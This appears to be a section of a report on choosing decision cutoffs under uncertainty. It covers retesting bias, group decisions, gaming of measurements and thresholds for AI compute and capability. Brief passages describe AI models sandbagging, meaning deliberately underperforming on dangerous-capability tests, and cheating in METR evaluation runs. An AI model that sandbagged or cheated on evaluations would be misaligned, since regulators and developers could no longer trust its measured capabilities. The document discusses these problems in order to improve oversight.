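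*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. It finds that simple methods sometimes beat complex ones at calculating how much capital a bank needs. The Bank of England's edition adds that this is most likely when data are limited or extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. That edition also reports that "fast-and-frugal" decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them, were about as good as standard regressions at predicting bank failure.

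The obvious reply is that these conditions are doing most of the work. Consider a model that predicts an outcome from k indicators and has to estimate a weight for each from n independent cases. If the unpredictable part of the outcome has variance s², errors in the weights add about s²k/n to the average squared error of a new prediction. A simple rule with no weights to estimate avoids that error but loses some information, which adds b². The full model therefore predicts better when

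n > ks²/b²

With 14 indicators and a b² equal to 5 percent of s², the full model needs more than 280 independent cases to predict better than the simple rule. The test on financial crises had 1,729 observations, but the six quarters before one crisis are very similar, and so are the readings from countries hit by the same crisis. If the observations carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the simple rule would predict better.

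More data favour the complex model only if the correct weights stay the same. If the financial system changes, weights estimated from old crises may be wrong, and a larger sample only makes them look more certain. A simple rule can also go out of date, and banks may respond to a limit on leverage by buying riskier assets.

The evidence from bank failures has a similar weakness, because much of it comes from a single global crisis. Someone who chooses the leverage ratio after seeing which banks failed has also fitted a rule to the past, even if the rule is simple. Regulators have nonetheless moved towards simpler rules. Trapanese's *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk* describes the final version of Basel III, the international standards for bank capital, as a step in that direction.

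A rule can also combine a simple cutoff with a complex risk model. Sarlin and von Schweinitz apply a fixed cutoff to a probability from a model with 14 indicators. They use the data only to estimate the risk and base the cutoff on preferences, which cannot be inferred from past crises.

### Cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate

An agency that cannot put a value on each type of error may still be able to say how often it will accept one of them. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a cutoff that keeps an average error at or below a chosen limit without a model of the noise. Suppose a gas company wants to miss no more than 10 percent of dangerous leaks and has readings from 20 past ones.

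1. Sort the past readings. Suppose the lowest are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the past leaks that it would have missed, and add one as if it were also certain to miss the next leak.
3. Divide by 21, the number of leaks including the next one.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which the result is at most 10 percent.

A cutoff just below 0.5 would have missed one of the 20 past leaks, which gives 2/21, or 9.5 percent. This is because the next leak, ranked with the 20 past ones, is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, and this cutoff misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest. A cutoff just below 0.6 would have missed two past leaks, which is exactly 10 percent of them, but the calculation gives 3/21, or 14 percent, so the company must choose the lower cutoff.

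The method also works for errors of different sizes, such as the share of leaking pipes that the company misses in each district. The loss in each case must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and must never rise when the cutoff falls. With n past cases and a limit of α, the condition is

(total past loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

To see why this works, suppose the company already knew the loss in the new case at every cutoff, and chose the highest cutoff that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases within the limit. Each of those cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss in the new case would also be within the limit. The actual method assumes the largest possible loss in the new case, so it never chooses a higher cutoff than this, and its loss can't be larger.

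With fewer than 9 past leaks, the method can guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 percent only by treating every reading as a leak. To guarantee at most 1 percent without doing that, it needs at least 99 past leaks. The method does not limit false alarms. In the two-state model with σ = 1, a cutoff that misses 10 percent of dangerous cases also stops 61 percent of safe ones.

The guarantee also applies to the average over all the records the company might have had, so the true miss rate with its actual record may be higher. With the cutoff just below the second-lowest of 20 readings, the true miss rate has a 39 percent chance of being above 10 percent and a 7 percent chance of being above 20 percent.

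Above all, new cases have to resemble the old ones. In the two-state model with σ = 0.5, a cutoff of 0.36 misses 10 percent of dangers. The same cutoff misses 25 percent if the average reading under danger falls from 1 to 0.7, and 26 percent if the average stays at 1 but σ doubles. The records may also be unrepresentative from the start, because the company has readings only from leaks that somebody found. If the undiscovered leaks had lower readings, the cutoff is too high for them.

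### Frozen cutoffs in new environments

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested cutoffs on computer-security alerts in a simulated company with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. Analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, so Canale allowed each detection method ten false alarms a day. Canale set the cutoffs in three simulated environments and applied them unchanged in seven others.

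The most successful methods combined weak signs of an attack on the same person or device into one risk score. With frozen cutoffs, these methods averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day across the seven test environments, but each exceeded ten a day in two to four of them.

All ten environments came from the same simulator with the same settings, so they differed only by chance. Even so, a cutoff that meets a false-alarm budget on average can be expected to exceed it in many environments. A team that has to stay within budget in almost every environment must aim for a lower average. For example, if the daily average varied between environments with a standard deviation of 1.5, the team would have to aim for 7.5 false alarms a day to exceed a budget of ten in only one environment in 20.

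Larger changes can reduce performance much more. Canale wrote ten new types of attack after tuning the detection rules on sixteen others. With the tuned rules alone, the share of attacks detected fell from 85 percent on the old types to 22 percent on the new ones. With the best method for combining signals, it fell from 97 to 30 percent. Changing the cutoff could not fully fix this because the rules had been designed for other attacks.

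Canale also tested classifiers on real computer files. One was trained on three months of files and tested on how well it detected malicious software in files from the next eleven months. Its area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986, so it still ranked malicious files above harmless ones extremely well. But a cutoff intended to flag 0.1 percent of harmless files flagged 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another. A different classifier, with a cutoff of 0.5, flagged 0.09 percent of harmless programs built with software tools represented in its training data and 29.9 percent of those built with other tools.

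The ROC curve can fail to show such problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the curve stays the same while a fixed cutoff produces far more alerts. Canale therefore recommends monitoring the number of alerts. Where nearly all cases are safe, a sudden increase shows that the cutoff may need to change, even before anyone has investigated which alerts were false.

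The simulated company had complete logs and reliable records linking people to devices, so Canale describes its positive results as best cases. On real logs from a single source, the same methods found almost nothing within the budget.

### Protecting against the worst case

When an agency has little confidence in its estimates, it can choose the minimax rule, the one whose worst possible average loss is smallest. In the two-state model with σ = 0.5, a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and an unknown base rate, the minimax cutoff is about −0.23. The average loss at that cutoff is 0.68 in both safe and dangerous cases, so it is the same whatever the base rate. Any other cutoff has a higher average loss at some base rate.

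If the base rate turns out to be 10 percent, this protection adds very little loss, since even the best cutoff would have lost 0.66. If it is 0.1 percent, never stopping would lose only 0.1, and the minimax rule loses far more than that. A minimax-regret rule limits this excess by minimizing the largest possible gap between its own loss and that of someone who had the missing information.

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) apply minimax regret to evidence of unknown quality. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a report favouring one of them is correct with a probability somewhere between 50 and 100 percent. Someone who knew that probability would adopt it as their belief. If regret is the squared difference from that belief, the belief that minimizes the worst-case regret is 75 percent, which is off by at most 25 points. A rule that minimized the worst-case loss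 would ignore the report, because it might be worthless. Given enough reports, the minimax-regret rule's belief converges on the truth if the reports are at all informative, but more slowly than the belief of someone who knows their quality, and in large samples its conclusion is always too weak.

The effect of an action can be as uncertain as the danger. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study how strongly a policymaker should act when the effect has to be estimated. Suppose an agency wants to cut pollution by 1 unit, and its loss is the squared distance from that target. Each unit of effort cuts pollution by θ, and the agency has an estimate, X, with a standard error of 0.5. If it treats the estimate as exact, it should make an effort of 1/X. A cautious rule that allows for the error is

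effort = X/(X² + 0.25)

The table assumes that the true effect is 1. Doing nothing always gives a loss of 1.

| Estimate X | Effort if the estimate were exact | Loss | Effort under the cautious rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 81.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Under the first rule, a low estimate results in an enormous effort, and the average loss from such errors can be infinite. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when a policy has several targets, the only minimax rule is to do nothing, whatever the data show. This is because the effects might be so badly matched to the targets that any response to the data adds only noise. They still recommend the cautious rule, because it does much better than doing nothing when the data are good. With a single policy instrument, the cautious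 rule's worst average loss is at most 10.4 percent above the minimax value.

Doing nothing is safe in the paper's model because the policymaker knows how far the outcomes are from the targets. A regulator facing an unknown danger lacks that knowledge, so the result does not justify inaction in general.

Worst-case reasoning does not always produce a cutoff either. Suppose a trial shows that a safety measure prevents two accidents per site each year, but the effect at other sites could be up to three higher or lower. At new sites, the measure could then cause one extra accident or prevent as many as five, and a larger trial at the same sites would not narrow that range. A single cutoff would have an agency introduce the measure at every new site, with a maximum regret of 1 accident per site, or at none, with a maximum regret of 5. Introducing it at five sixths of the sites lowers the maximum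 to 0.83. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, find that partial or randomized action can be optimal in a class of such problems.

For a new technology, there may be no useful risk estimate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a developer that learns privately about a technology's effects, both by expanding its use and by waiting. The regulator does not know how this learning will unfold. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow per unit of time, whereas *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) proposed a limit on quantity that changes over time. The speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee over all the ways the learning might happen. It is the only rule with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will not later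 want to abandon it.

Limiting how fast a technology's use grows can reduce the harm done before anyone detects it. Suppose that evidence of harm appears two months after use reaches the scale that causes it. If use doubles every month, it will be four times that scale by then. If growth is capped at 10 percent a month, use will be only 21 percent above that scale. But the cap also delays harmless technologies, which would take about 24 months to grow tenfold instead of just over three.

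Even a worst-case guarantee depends on ruling out some possibilities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies proposals for slowing AI development that would limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. A regulator can meet both limits only if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. In Gan's main scenario, research has to cut the risk from the final model by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress, and the deadline allows 30 months for all of development. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits. The assumed rate is a judgement by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured it.

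## Repeated tests, several decision-makers and gamed measurements

The methods discussed so far for setting a cutoff assume that nobody picks which readings count. In practice, a developer whose product fails a test may repeat it, and an analyst who ranks a hundred dangers may report only the worst. Such choices favour readings with errors in one direction, so errors that would otherwise cancel out bias the result instead.

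### Retesting until a pass

Suppose a dangerous system has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test, and its owner may repeat the test. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

An owner with unlimited attempts will eventually pass, after 20 tries on average. The probabilities add up as they do for a risk repeated over many separate decisions, but here every attempt tests the same system, and retesting doesn't make it any less dangerous.

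Submitting the best of several readings has the same effect, even if each reading was taken honestly. The lowest of ten independent readings is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. At σ = 0.5 in the two-state model, this is a bias of 0.77, more than three quarters of the distance between a dangerous system and a safe one.

An inspector who sees only that a system passed, and not how many attempts it took, cannot tell how strongly the pass indicates safety. With σ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.18, 5 percent of dangerous systems and 64 percent of safe systems pass on the first attempt. The table shows what the inspector should conclude from a pass if 10 percent of systems are dangerous.

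| What the inspector knows | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| The system passed its only test | 0.9% |
| The system passed at least one of ten tests | 4.3% |
| The system failed nine tests and then passed | 98% |

The simplest remedy is to count every attempt, which requires owners to register each test before they run it. The inspector can then average the readings. With ten readings, applying a cutoff of 0.74 to their average keeps the miss rate at 5 percent and stops fewer than one safe system in 100,000.

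If the inspector knows how many attempts the owner may make but not the results, the inspector can only make the cutoff stricter. Keeping the miss rate over ten attempts at 5 percent requires a miss rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, which puts the cutoff at −0.28. A safe system then fails 72 percent of individual tests, and 3.5 percent of safe systems fail all ten. A stricter cutoff is much worse than averaging the readings because it uses only the lowest one.

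These figures assume independent errors, which are the worst case for retesting. If a flaw in the test affects every attempt in the same way, retrying doesn't give a dangerous system a new chance to pass, but averaging the results doesn't reduce the error either. An owner who has repaired a fault has a good reason to test again, since the earlier readings were taken before the repair. The inspector should still ask for evidence of the repair other than the new pass.

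### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt in Australia. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses this example to illustrate how, when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

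In their model, each of N people wants to act only if the action is good for everyone. Each estimates its true value V with an independent, normally distributed error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − Φ(−V)ᴺ

Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased, when V is −1 (a harmful action) this chance is 16 percent for one person, 58 percent for five and 97 percent for twenty.

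In the two-state model with σ = 0.5, a cutoff of 0.5 misses 16 percent of dangerous projects. This cutoff is optimal for one decision-maker when 10 percent of projects are dangerous and a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If five decision-makers each apply it to their own reading of the same project, and any of them can go ahead, a dangerous project goes ahead 58 percent of the time and the average loss rises from 0.29 to 0.52.

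The cutoff fails because each decision-maker ignores the evidence in the others' decisions to stop. Suppose one of the five has a reading of 0, the average for a safe project, and learns that the other four chose to stop. Each of those decisions is 5.3 times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is safe. Together with the reading, the four decisions raise the probability of danger from 10 to 92 percent.

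Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group should share its information if possible. Otherwise, each person can demand stronger evidence before acting, as a careful auction bidder bids less than the item seems to be worth. In their example, V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate at which someone should act rises from 0 for a person alone to 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. In the two-state example with five decision-makers, the best common cutoff falls from 0.5 to about −0.07, which reduces the average loss to 0.12. This is lower than one person could achieve, because five readings contain more information than one.

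A group can also give the decision to a single member or institution. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's tendency to act too often, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's errors.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational people would avoid this trap. They would realize that their choice matters only when nobody else acts, and would treat the others' inaction as a warning. But if everyone held back regardless of their own evidence, inaction would no longer be a warning, and each person would again have a reason to act. In the post's equilibrium, people with favourable evidence act only some of the time. In its example, 15 researchers must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, using evidence that is right 75 percent of the time. Each researcher with favourable evidence publishes with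 a probability of about 15 percent.

If harmful and beneficial papers are equally common, that equilibrium still performs much worse than pooling the evidence. When a paper is harmful, at least one researcher publishes it 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone simply follows their own evidence. When a paper is beneficial, nobody publishes it 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in only 1.7 percent of cases.

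The record of real unilateral action may be better than the model suggests. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their case for restraint. One possible reason is that people who act alone often risk their jobs or reputations, so they already demand stronger evidence than the people in the model.

### One approval or unanimous approval

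Economists have studied the same problem in the design of organizations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator approves it, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects but rejects fewer good ones than a hierarchy.

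*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, in which a project needs a set number of votes to be approved, and examines which number is best. The next table applies this to five evaluators with independent readings, σ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5. The base rate is again 10 percent and a false alarm has a loss of 1.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous projects approved | Safe projects blocked | Average loss if a miss costs 9 | Average loss if a miss costs 100 |
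|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.52 | 5.78 |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18.1% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Five of five | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Requiring a simple majority to approve a project works best when the loss from a miss is 9, and requiring four of the five votes works best when it is 100. Even at 100, requiring unanimity does worse than requiring four votes because it blocks too many safe projects. Averaging the five readings and applying the same cutoff would do better than any vote, with losses of 0.02 and 0.14, because a vote doesn't take into account how far each reading is from the cutoff.

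Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse. When every member has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if all its signatories ratify it. If 20 evaluators like those in the table each had a veto, they would block 97 percent of safe projects. Members with a veto should therefore require stronger evidence to object than they would if they were deciding alone. For five evaluators and a loss of 9 for a miss, the best shared cutoff is about 1.07.

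Sah and Stiglitz also consider how much work evaluation takes. If evaluators work in sequence, a hierarchy's second evaluator sees only the projects that the first approved, which would be 77 percent of them with these error rates. A polyarchy's second evaluator would see only the 23 percent that the first rejected. So when most projects are safe, using a hierarchy to protect against misses takes more work and also blocks more good projects.

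### A race with no measurement error

Several decision-makers can go past a sound stopping point even if they all know exactly how large the danger is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a risky technology. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard, which is the arrival rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Stopping is permanent, and the hazard disappears only when both firms have stopped.

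If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional growth in profit from further development, with the rival's technology held fixed. Suppose this growth is 0.5 per unit of time, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The firms then stop after

ln(0.5/0.1)/0.4 = 4.0 units of time

If each firm's progress reduces the other's profit at a rate of 0.25, both would have preferred to stop together after about 2.3 units, so competition has already taken them too far. The race still ends, because a firm that stops at 4.0 knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

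Suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground while the hazard continues, so each firm would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example starts beyond the stopping point, with a constant hazard of 1, so both firms should stop immediately. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times current profit to each firm, while stopping together is worth 10 times. But if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in the example ends in a stop. More generally, if news arrives quickly enough and some further conditions hold, the average overshoot is of the same order as the average delay.

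When news is slow, never stopping is not the only equilibrium, so the result shows that disaster is possible but not inevitable. But if each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and the firms have too little trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster.

Faster news can then do harm, because it reduces the loss from waiting. A firm that would have stopped at the same moment as its rival may prefer to wait briefly for confirmation. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, an immediate joint stop is an equilibrium. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so in no equilibrium are both firms certain to race forever. But this guarantee is weak at this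 level of trust. The upper limit on the chance that two firms willing to stop still race forever is close to 100 percent just below 0.56, and about 30 percent even when news is instant.

A better measurement of the hazard would change none of this, because the firms already know how large the hazard is. They need a reliable way to confirm that a rival has stopped, or an agreement that removes the advantage of waiting. The model leaves out the possibility that firms stop and later start again, which would make any agreement harder to maintain.

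### The optimizer's curse

Retesting makes a danger look too small, but ranking dangers by estimated size has the opposite effect on the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is lower than the estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options all have a true value of 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, the same figure as for the best of ten test results.

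The effect is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to change the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this conclusion did not change. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the group average, as in the well example. This lowers the top estimate but changes the ranking only if some estimates are noisier than others.

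*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), a forum post by titotal, uses a model to apply the idea to threats that could wipe out humanity.

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with a minimum of one in 10 million. Each tenfold increase in probability makes a threat ten times rarer.
2. Multiply each probability by a random error. About two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
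3. Rank the threats by estimated probability and compare the top estimate with the true value.

Over thousands of runs, the top estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000. In another version, half the threats were well studied and had smaller errors, typically within a factor of 10, while the rest were speculative. The speculative threat with the highest estimate then seemed 175 times as dangerous as the well-studied threat with the highest estimate, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous.

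In the comments, dan.pandori argued that the model's result came entirely from assuming errors that were too large and true probabilities that were too similar. In response, titotal reran the model with smaller errors and a wider spread of threats, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another objection was that combining many people's estimates reduces noise. But according to the post, people who study these threats influence each other, so they may share the same errors.

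A commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model has almost no high-probability threats and no process for learning from evidence. He thought several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked the risks, and that later evidence had supported them. Jim Buhler questioned the group average. A new health programme is probably about as effective as similar programmes, but it isn't clear what an unprecedented threat should be compared with. This seems the most serious difficulty, because the size of the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution of true probabilities, which nobody can observe.

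The median is also the wrong figure for deciding how much to spend on a threat, because expected loss depends on the average. In the original model, a threat with an estimated probability of 1 percent has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million. The average is much higher, about 1 in 85,000, because a few of these threats are very dangerous. Measured against the average, the estimate is about 850 times too high, which is still a large error but far smaller than the factor of about 30,000 implied by the median.

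As a commenter called MaxReith pointed out, when all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat that ranks first is still the best one to work on, however much the curse exaggerates its estimate. The curse matters more to an agency that acts when an estimate passes an absolute cutoff, because exaggeration alone can push the estimate for a small risk past it.

### Pressure on the measurement

Another commenter, simon, warned that a funder who predictably picks the top option will attract biased information from people who want to be picked. Spreading the money over several good options reduces their incentive to supply it.

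The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a company can meet a pollution limit by cleaning its exhaust, but it can also tune its engines to run cleanly only under test conditions, which lowers the reading without reducing the danger.

Taking more measurements averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove the bias created when someone deliberately pushes every reading in the same direction. The table shows the miss rate in the two-state model with σ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5 when the owner of a dangerous system can lower all its readings by a fixed amount.

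| Readings averaged | No gaming | Readings lowered by 0.3 | Readings lowered by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 34.5% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Averaging still works if the gaming is too weak to bring a dangerous system's average reading below the cutoff. If the gaming is strong enough to do that, averaging more readings makes the system more likely to pass, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes push the result above the cutoff.

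A precise test can make gaming easier. To have a 95 percent chance of passing one test at σ = 0.5, the owner of a dangerous system must lower its average reading by 1.32. At σ = 0.1, a reduction of 0.66 is enough, because the owner needs much less margin against a reading that is high by chance.

When owners can control their readings closely, many will aim just below the cutoff. The readings then cluster on that side, leaving a gap on the other. Suppose 100 readings fall within a narrow band around the cutoff. If nobody were aiming for it, about 50 would be on each side, with a standard deviation of 5, so finding 80 just below would be strong evidence that something had moved them. Nobody could tell from this count which owners were responsible, or whether they had lowered the danger or only the reading. Moving the cutoff would not solve the problem, since owners can aim just below the new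 one.

Keeping tests secret makes it harder for the owner of a dangerous system to pass them without reducing the danger. Suppose an inspector has 20 tests, and the owner has learned to pass 5 of them every time but has only a 5 percent chance of passing each of the others. If the inspector always uses one of those 5, the system always passes. If the inspector picks one of the 20 at random, the chance of passing falls to 29 percent. The inspector must limit retries, however, or one of the 5 will eventually come up. Each use can also reveal a test's contents, so the inspector needs a supply of new tests. Secrecy also makes the tests hard for outsiders to check.

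Random audits work differently. The inspector examines some cases much more thoroughly, by a method that is harder to fool, and penalizes any owner caught gaming. If gaming saves the owner G, an audit detects it with probability d and the penalty is F, an owner who cares only about money will be deterred when the share of cases audited exceeds

G/(dF)

If gaming saves the owner $2 million, an audit detects it 80 percent of the time and the penalty is $50 million, the inspector must audit more than 5 percent of cases to deter it. The audits must include cases with readings well below the cutoff, because successful gaming produces such readings. Deterrence fails if the owner cannot pay the penalty, or if the system being tested does the gaming itself and fines don't affect its behavior, as when an AI model deliberately underperforms.

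Audits also measure the size of the bias. If 50 randomly chosen cases have routine readings that average 0.3 below their true values, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of that average is only 0.07. The inspector can then correct the cutoff for the average bias. But applying the same correction to everyone penalizes honest owners and lets through those who game the most, and owners may respond by gaming more.

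## Cutoffs on estimates of AI capability and risk

Governments and AI developers set cutoffs on three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability is how well the model performs dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Regulators ultimately want to limit risk, but nobody can measure it directly, and estimates are much noisier than measurements of compute or capability.

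### Training compute

A developer can calculate almost exactly how much compute it takes to train a model. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. This model falls below that cutoff, but training it on twice as much text would put it above. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order used the same figure for reporting duties until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

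Compute can be measured precisely and still be a noisy sign of what a model can do, just as the particle count in a cargo smoke detector can be precise and still be a noisy sign of fire. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a model just under a fixed cutoff can do what took eight times as much compute at the start.

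For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts, from government, business, academia and civil society, rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Regulators should not rely on compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
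| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
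| Passing a risk threshold should strictly determine the decision | 0.00 |

The experts wanted risk estimates to inform decisions, but had no collective view on whether the estimates should determine them. Participants from the private sector slightly disagreed with using compute even to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others agreed (0.79). Fewer than half of the invited experts took part. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked participants whether thresholds were a good tool, which may have made thresholds seem desirable.

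### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter deployment controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these frameworks cover what a developer must do as capability rises, but give little guidance on which customers may have access to that capability.

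Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a good threshold as one that requires a measure of safeguards to reach a set level once a measure of danger reaches its own set level, and requires the developer to pause if it cannot achieve that. They scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and every developer scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

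The vagueness matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Many frameworks also measure danger relative to a baseline. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most compare a new model with existing AI systems, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. For example, if each new model may add up to 10 percent to the risk of the previous one, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without any of them breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, and that capability thresholds often omit external conditions such as the number and skill of potential attackers. These conditions change,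 so the same capability can be more dangerous in one year than in another.

### What would a 24-hour cutoff decide?

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's ability to work alone by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

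If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, whether Mythos Preview needed them would depend on which number the developer compared with the cutoff. The central estimate of 16 hours would not trigger the safeguards, but the upper end of the interval would. If this is a 95 percent interval and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours is about 41 percent. If the median is instead 16 hours and the upper end stays the same, the chance is about 26 percent.

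Whether GPT-5.6 Sol crosses a cutoff would depend on how METR scores cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried to complete the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. A narrower statistical interval would not resolve this problem. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and a 24-fold difference corresponds to about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

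Comparing an estimate with a cutoff doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an organization that accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and the organization has no other evidence, there is a 24 percent chance that the true score is above the threshold.

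### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise arises because a test contains a limited number of tasks. If a model completes 15 of 30 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 32 to 68 percent.

Some tests are too easy to measure the best models. METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours and one with a horizon of 300 hours would both complete nearly all of them, so the test could barely distinguish the two models. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises testers to include tasks at the critical level of difficulty and within some margin of it.

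Weak elicitation means the testers failed to get the model's best performance, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a break-in 10 percent of the time looks fairly harmless in a test with one attempt per target, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that many frameworks don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, so a test without expert users can also underestimate the risk.

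A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might train this behavior into the model to avoid regulation, or the model might do it on its own. The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors check whether the developer trained it to underperform.

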